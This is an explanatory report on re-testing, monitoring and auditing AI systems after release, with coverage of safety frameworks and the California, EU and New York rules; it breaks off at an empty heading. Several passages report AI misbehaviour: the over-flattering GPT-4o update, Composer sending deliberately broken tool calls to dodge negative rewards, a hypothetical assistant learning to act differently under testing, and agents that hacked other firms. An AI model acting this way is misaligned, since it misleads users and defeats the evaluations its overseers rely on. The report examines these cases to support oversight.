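# Re-evaluating and auditing AI systems after release, and how staff can raise concerns

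## Checking an AI system after release

Checks after release help a company or outsiders find out whether an AI system that passed its tests at launch is still safe and reliable. The company can repeat the tests, monitor the system in use, let an independent party examine its claims, and give staff a way to report problems. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe testing before release as the usual practice in machine learning, and argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only afterwards. They partly blame competition, which rewards companies more for shipping quickly than for studying what they have shipped. Theirs is a position paper and does not count how often systems go wrong after release, but the number of parts in a working system helps explain how such problems arise.

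### The parts of a deployed system

A furniture retailer that wants a customer-service assistant on its website might rent a model trained by a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic and build the rest of the assistant around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text of a conversation into a reply. Everything else in the table below is ordinary software, writing or people, and most of it is much easier to change than the model.

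| Part | In the retailer's assistant | How it can change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, which the laboratory trains and runs | The laboratory trains it further, or puts a newer version behind the same product name |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that customers do not see, such as "offer refunds only within 30 days" | An employee of the retailer edits a line |
| Tools | Connections that let the model act: look up an order, issue a refund | The retailer adds a tool or raises a spending limit |
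| Filters | Separate programs that block certain messages on the way in or out | Either company loosens a filter that stops too many honest customers |
| Reference material | The returns policy and the product catalogue | Someone updates a page and forgets that the assistant reads it |
| Users | Customers | New groups arrive, and people share tricks that work |

Suppose the retailer launches the assistant in January with permission only to look up orders. A wrong answer about refunds is then an annoyance that a human agent can put right. In March the retailer connects the refund tool, and the assistant now pays out money when it makes the same mistake. A check of the model alone would miss this change, because the weights are the same and the laboratory's test results still describe them correctly.

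Knowledge of the system is also split between two companies. The laboratory knows how it trained the model but may know little about the retailer's refund rules, while the retailer knows its rules but cannot inspect the model's weights. Vadlamani and colleagues argue more generally that a model seldom works alone, and that failures can start in data collection or in the connections between components, where a test of the model would miss them.

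Users can make a test result out of date even if no one changes the software. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. People set out to teach it to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A laboratory's own staff are also users. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can begin before public release and may give the model access to the company's code and computers.

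### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

Before launch, the retailer writes 500 customer messages, some asking for refunds the customer is not owed, and counts how often the assistant grants them. This is an evaluation, which tests what a system can do or tends to do under set conditions. Setting the conditions is useful because the retailer can run the same messages again in June and compare the results.

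If the assistant makes no mistakes in 500 independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on its error rate of about 3 divided by 500, or 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 20,000 real conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 120 mistakes daily. This estimate applies only if real customers write the way the test messages do. Sometimes a product also behaves differently when tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Vadlamani and colleagues use this case as a warning about relying on benchmarks, the fixed tests developers use to compare models.

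Monitoring is continuous observation of the system in real use. The retailer's software counts refunds per hour and raises an alarm when the number jumps, and an employee reads a sample of conversations each week. Monitoring can catch a trick that nobody thought to include in the 500 messages, but only after the first customers have used it. Some failures also leave no sign, as when a customer believes a wrong answer and so doesn't complain.

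In an audit, someone who didn't do the work checks whether claims about a system or a company's practices are true. Suppose the team behind the assistant has told the retailer's directors that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. An auditor asks for the test records, checks that the tested version is the one now running, looks for cases left out of the count, and repeats some of the trials. The result depends heavily on how exactly the team worded its claim.

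Vadlamani and colleagues recount a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had more often marked Black defendants as high-risk. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about what "fair" required, and further checking could not settle that disagreement.

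Terms vary across the field. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" to include the continuous observation that this report calls monitoring. The narrower sense of "auditing" is worth keeping because a team that monitors its own product has not had anyone else check its work.

### What staff know

A tester running the 500 test messages might notice that the assistant refunds anyone who mentions a death in the family. Her manager, with a launch date to meet, might call those cases unrealistic and remove them from the set, which would improve the score. Both of them would know about the weakness, but the assistant would pass a later evaluation that used the shortened set. Monitoring would not reveal the weakness until customers discovered it, and an auditor who received only the final files would find them in order.

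Reports from staff are a fourth source of information, alongside evaluation, monitoring and audit. They concern the company's conduct more than the system's behaviour, such as a skipped test, a pass mark changed after the results came in, or an objection overruled by a manager. Vadlamani and colleagues list five kinds of auditor, from internal teams, with the deepest technical access, to ordinary users, with the least. The list leaves out employees who disagree with their own team, although they may have the team's full access and may have a reason to use it.

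Real cases resemble the invented one. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people inside OpenAI, that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to keep a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Whoever was right, nobody could have learned the schedule by testing GPT-4o. A well-known example of an overruled objection comes from spaceflight. On the evening before the launch of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

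A staff report is one person's account and can be wrong. The tester's manager, for example, might have had good grounds for dropping those cases. The usual standard is therefore good faith, meaning that the person reasonably believes the concern may be true, even if it turns out to be false. The company then has to investigate to establish the facts.

### Where the practices come from

Banks have checked their models on a schedule for much longer than AI companies have. A bank's model might be a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank regulators, told banks to review each model at least once a year and generally to have it validated by people who neither built it nor use it. A bank's validators can compare predictions with outcomes because borrowers eventually repay or do not, but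 nobody at the furniture retailer may ever learn whether the assistant's advice on a sofa was right.

The model for staff reporting came from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA opened a reporting system for the whole industry. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

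### Safety frameworks

The largest AI developers set their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, and publish them in a document called a safety framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve frameworks existed, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

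Most of them use capability thresholds. The company describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits to particular safeguards if the model has it. One of OpenAI's "High" thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

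The frameworks agree less on what matters most after release. By METR's count, all twelve include some form of oversight and measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Nine cover when or how often the company will evaluate, and seven cover elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out a model's full abilities. Eight set conditions for halting development. METR counted what companies had written down as of December 2025, and companies revise these documents. The counts don't show whether companies do what they wrote.

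A safety framework also covers only weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, so it would not help the furniture retailer with its refunds.

### The rules in California, the European Union and New York

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that the law also makes these frameworks binding, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own. The New York State Legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy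 more than a billion dollars' worth of property, through certain kinds of model behaviour, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

One chapter of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps that developers of these models can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed it and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

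Lawmakers in all three places decide who their laws cover based on how much computing was used to train a model, measured in individual arithmetic operations.

| Rules | Whom they cover | When they take effect | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
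| EU AI Act, safety rules for general-purpose models | Companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office exempts them | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

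The European threshold is ten times lower, and the fines are much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets them as a percentage of turnover, which comes to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The fines in both American states apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. New York also charges large developers $1,000 a day if they operate there without filing a disclosure statement. It leaves enforcement to public officials, since the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. All three sets of rules also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the Californian and European ones protect certain employees who raise concerns.

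None of these frontier rules apply to the retailer, because it does not train its own models. Other parts of the EU Act might still apply, depending on what the system is for.

The RAISE Act, as New York first enacted it in 2025, would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), set the date at 1 January 2027, and that date has not changed since. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that developers could begin to register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirmed the January deadline a week later. The Chip Dispatch article also gives January as the start of SB 53. Illinois has passed a law on frontier models too, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

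The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI components in regulated products, but kept the dates for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

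The American dates are less secure than the European ones because Congress can override state law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do this. New York has continued to prepare, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

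## Why an evaluation result goes out of date

Safety frameworks and the new laws rely heavily on evaluations, but each evaluation describes a system only as it was when tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers who use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit. The result then counts as evidence for up to a year. The rule depends on the tool behaving much the same in the eleventh month as in the first, which is often doubtful for tools built on a rented language model.

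### The provider changes the model behind a name

A company that rents a model includes a model name in each request, and the provider decides which model answers. Some names are aliases, such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which the provider points at newer versions over time. Others are pinned, usually with a date or version number, and should always refer to the same model.

The model behind an alias can change a great deal without any announcement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. A second model played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants graded each reply for flattery, harmful advice, pushback and similar behaviour. When the team repeated the test two months later through the same alias, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The sample was small, with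 14 conversations per condition, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately.

The best-known work on this subject dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Some variation is normal even within a single version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that a single version gave different answers to a repeated question in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases.

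Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that providers had not disclosed. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. These numbers always fluctuate a little, so the team counted only large jumps. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may have been trivial.

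Using a pinned model name reduces the risk that a result will go out of date, but does not remove it. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. However, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned Claude model had changed. One component of its bias had halved while a closely related one had stayed exactly the same, and the model had begun refusing two veterinary questions. A single overall score could have hidden these changes.

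### The same test a year later

Facchini directly measured how long a result lasts. In the test, a language model plays a venture capitalist who reads a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. Each of the 36 names suggests a gender and one of six origins. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represent an elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology an ordinary one.

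A full run takes 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests in all. By the second date only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. The "elite gap" in the table is the average investment in founders from elite universities minus the average for other founders, counting a refusal as zero.

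| Model tested in 2025 | What happened to it | Elite gap, 2025 | Successor | Elite gap, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini had used | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
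| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1 had a pinned name, and the 2026 prompts were byte-for-byte identical to those of 2025. Facchini estimated nine effects, covering education, gender, origin and the university's country, and found that as a set they had shifted. The p-value was 0.005, so a shift this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. The elite gap fell to €12,966. An advantage for French names over White American ones, which was 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, disappeared. Five weeks later the elite gap was almost the same as in September.

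This evidence is suggestive but not strong. None of the nine changes was significant by itself under the stricter statistical test, which treats the 36 names as the sample. Facchini also settled on the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data. Each 2026 run was repeated only once, which is too few to show how much results vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the test in 2026, changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's elite gap did in a year. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model had answered, so the cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown.

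The preference for elite universities was very stable. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations when Facchini tried six models on six kinds of business. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, and chose it because it was large and common enough to track. Its form changed, most clearly between two DeepSeek models. The older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. A test that measured only the sums given to funded founders would have recorded an improvement.

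A newer model is not necessarily better. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports 40 comparisons between successive generations of open models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

Facchini also read the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model, and the notice the companies promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months, but gave three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog.

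From all this Facchini derives four routines for companies that use someone else's model:

1. Use a pinned version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint (a code that some providers return with each reply) as a reason to test again.
3. Test the decision itself as well as the amount. The furniture retailer would count how often its assistant grants refunds, as well as how large they are.
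4. Keep the prompt, its version and the scoring rules with the results, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.

The second routine depends on the provider giving some sign of a change. Facchini found the shift in GPT-4.1 by repeating the test on a set date, which is one reason to keep a schedule of tests as well as a list of triggers.

### The over-flattering GPT-4o

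Sometimes the provider tests a changed model before release and still misses a problem. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. It finished rolling out one of them on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version went too far in pleasing users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

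OpenAI had combined several changes to training that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers users gave a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users liked it in a small trial. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which the new training had rewarded. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

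Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions and released it. BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic* describes screenshots people posted over the following weekend of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let doubts like those of its testers block a release even when quantitative results are good.

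### Prompts, filters and servers change

Anthropic has described two periods in which Claude's answers got worse although nobody had retrained the model. The first, in August and September 2025, is the subject of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company found three separate faults in the systems that run Claude:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
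- A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A bug in the software that translates code for Google's chips sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration.

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

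The second period, in March and April 2026, affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again gives three causes, this time in the product built around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, to shorten waiting times. Tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company considered an acceptable trade-off. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change a month later. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude no longer had access to its reasons for what it was doing. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of testing and trial use by staff. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning had hidden the bug in most sessions.

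The last cause was an instruction in the system prompt, added on 16 April, for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company removed the instruction. Here too, users had noticed the overall decline first, and Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce it. Anthropic wrote both accounts itself, though it was unusually frank about what its tests missed.

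Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Safety filters can also change. Facchini notes that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service in July 2026 with the same weights but a new filter.

The software around a model can greatly affect how it behaves. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through the API, the direct connection that programmers use. Harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, while the version in ChatGPT referred people to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so testers can't apply a standard correction to results from the API.

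### Users find new purposes

Another reason OpenAI gave for the GPT-4o failure was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus of its safety work. Tests aimed at malicious users did not cover someone asking whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI gave no figures for the increase in personal use, and because the model also changed, the case doesn't show how much harm the new use would have caused on its own.

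An old result can remain true but stop being useful when the users change. Suppose the retailer's customers start asking whether a cot is safe for a newborn. The assistant may handle the 500 test messages about refunds as well as ever, but those messages don't test how it answers questions about cots.

### Testers learn to get more out of a model

An evaluation can also underestimate a model because the testers don't yet know how to bring out its abilities. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and the score of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent with no change to the model itself.

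Settings and tools still affect the scores of newer models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a comparison of coding systems in which Composer 2.5, a model from the software company Cursor, beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when those two ran with less reasoning or inside Cursor's own tool. A score therefore applies to the combination of model, settings and tools that was tested.

The problem is more serious for dangerous abilities, which neither example involves. Testers can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but if they fail, they have shown only that their methods were not enough, and someone may find a better method next month. Safety frameworks depend heavily on these negative results, because a company that finds no dangerous ability may release the model with fewer safeguards.

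### The system learns during use

In all these cases the weights stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) is about models that keep adjusting their weights while people use them, a process researchers call continual learning.

Today a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and releases it. An outside institute can test the frozen model and know that users will get the same one. With continual learning, the model would change slightly each time it learned. New learning can also overwrite safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

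The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even if nobody sets out to corrupt it. It might also learn hacking techniques from security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, since CodeBot could learn from the tests too.

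The Initiative suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be re-evaluated, or require logs of what it has learned. It also suggests that developers could keep safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't learn, or check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. The Initiative considers none of these ready for use. It wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not reached the leading models at scale and was probably still some way off.

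An evaluation can go out of date without a new model version, as happened when Claude got worse in 2025. The essay, however, treats an evaluation of today's frozen models as valid until the next version. It also sets aside memory, where a product stores facts about a user and looks them up later, because a company can delete a stored fact far more easily than it can remove something from the weights. But memory can still change behaviour, and OpenAI found that it made ChatGPT's flattery worse in some cases.

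Cursor's Composer, which is already on sale, is similar to CodeBot. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described in March 2026 how it trains Composer on customers' work. It collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and can release a new version every five hours.

Composer still differs from CodeBot. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* explains that each version is frozen while people use it, and that Cursor runs it through a set of evaluations before release. Evaluators therefore always have a definite model to test, but very little time to do it. If Cursor released versions at full speed, an outside evaluator who needed two weeks would deliver a report on a model that Cursor had since replaced 67 times.

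Composer also learned some bad habits from its rewards. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's account, it began making deliberately broken requests to its tools to avoid negative rewards, and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits. These faults concern the quality of its work and don't show that its safety training weakened. On other measures it improved, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3 per cent. The GPT-4o update is closer to what the Initiative fears, since OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users and it became too agreeable in a single ordinary update.

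## Deciding when to evaluate again

No company can rerun all its evaluations after every change, so each needs a rule for when old results are no longer valid. Companies use three kinds of rules.

| Kind of rule | When the company tests again | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar interval | A fixed time after the last evaluation | The furniture retailer reruns its 500 refund messages every six months | A fault that appears the day after a test lasts at least until the next one |
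| Growth | When a model's abilities, or the computing power behind it, have grown by a set factor | A laboratory tests again after a fourfold increase | Changes that need no extra computing power, such as a new tool |
| Trigger | When an event on a list occurs | The retailer connects the refund tool | Events missing from the list, and changes the company never hears about |

Growth rules mainly suit companies that train models. Computing power alone is a poor measure, because better training methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Some laboratories therefore use effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. In an example from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), using three times as much computing with methods that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

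The rules work best together, so that a new evaluation is due as soon as any one of them applies. Suppose the retailer evaluates its assistant in January and plans to evaluate again after six months and whenever it adds a tool. When it connects the refund tool in March, it tests refunds straight away. If that evaluation covers only refunds, everything else is still due in July.

Testing on a fixed schedule can catch unannounced changes, such as the shift in GPT-4.1, but it is slow. Testing every six months would almost certainly have missed the over-flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days of its release.

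### Anthropic's three-month rule

Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic evaluated its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to allow for improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and prompts. The results could stop the company's work. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

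An interval between evaluations is safe only if a model cannot become dangerous before the next one. Anthropic therefore added a buffer, meant to ensure that its evaluations gave warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still fall short of that level. This works only if testers can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic later conceded that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, and it dropped the fixed number.

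Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the October 2024 entry lists four ways the company had not fully followed its own rules. One was that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which it said had given its testers time to improve their elicitation. Another was that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

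The new policy kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval from three months to six "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

Anthropic gave a serious reason for doubling its deadline after missing it by a trivial three days, though it may simply have wanted an easier one. When testers are rushed, their failure to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

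### Frequent tests or thorough tests

The following hypothetical example uses numbers to illustrate the choice between frequent and thorough tests.

Suppose a fault starts at a random time, a company tests every T months, and each test independently catches the fault with probability p. On average the fault starts halfway between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 months later. The company needs 1/p tests on average to catch the fault, and each test after the first adds another T months. The average delay is therefore

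T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

| | Each test catches 80% of faults | Each test catches 50% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Test every 6 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Test every 3 months | 2.25 months | 4.5 months |

If a thorough test every six months catches 80 per cent of faults and a hurried one every three months catches half, both schedules take 4.5 months on average to find a fault. At that 80 per cent rate, Anthropic's old three-month interval would have been better only if the hurried tests caught more than half. Anthropic published no estimate of either rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change to six months made detection faster or slower.

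The two schedules spread the delays differently. The hurried test finds half of all faults within three months, while the thorough one finds 40 per cent. After a year, the hurried test has still missed about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the thorough one. A company might prefer the hurried test if it fears quick damage, and the thorough one if it fears a fault persisting for years.

The assumption that tests are independent favours frequent testing, but testers who don't know how to bring out an ability, or never thought to look for a problem, will probably miss it again next time. No test in OpenAI's launch process measured flattery, so running those tests twice as often would not have revealed it.

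How much quality a company loses by testing more often depends on what makes its tests good. For the retailer, it may be mostly the number of messages. Suppose a fault makes the assistant grant a wrongful refund in 1 per cent of relevant conversations, and a single wrongful refund in the test is enough to reveal it. A test with 160 messages then catches the fault about 80 per cent of the time, and one with 69 messages about half the time. Running 69 messages four times a year would find the fault as fast as running 160 messages twice a year, with slightly fewer messages in total. A laboratory that looks for dangerous abilities depends much more on skilled people who need weeks to build tools and try out prompts. If it halves the time for each test, each one may achieve much less than half as much.

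Many faults start when the company itself changes something. If each change triggers a test, the company no longer waits an average of T/2 months for the first test, and the average delay in finding these faults falls to T(1/p − 1). The thorough six-monthly schedule then takes 1.5 months on average, and the hurried three-monthly one takes 3. A company with reliable triggers can therefore use a longer interval between scheduled tests, provided that it spends the extra time improving them.

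### Risk Reports since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new text has no set interval for evaluations and no fourfold rule. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. The report must include evaluation results for each of these models. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to repeat a test on a model that has not changed, so the deadline applies more to the analysis than to the tests.

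Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting or by automating research. The analysis is due within 30 days.

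The 30 days run from the day Anthropic reaches this conclusion, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching it, so a model could be in use inside the company for some time before the 30 days begin. The regular reports have a firmer minimum, since they must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to use such models internally still look reasonable.

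Anthropic had already used comparison with an earlier model as a trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Comparing two models is easier, although "clearly" and "significantly" leave the company much discretion.

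Anthropic has revised the text four times since the rewrite. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. This version allows a Risk Report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted to make the reports more thorough without having to add last-minute developments, and it gave much the same reason for the longer interval in 2024. As a result, a model released just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, unless it is capable enough to need its own analysis. The public would still have some information, because Anthropic also publishes a system card, which describes a model and its test results, with new releases.

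Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published six months after the first, lists as a limitation of its analysis that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, six months is too long an interval for a company that trains several models in that time, and the analyses done between reports matter a great deal.

### Other companies and the law

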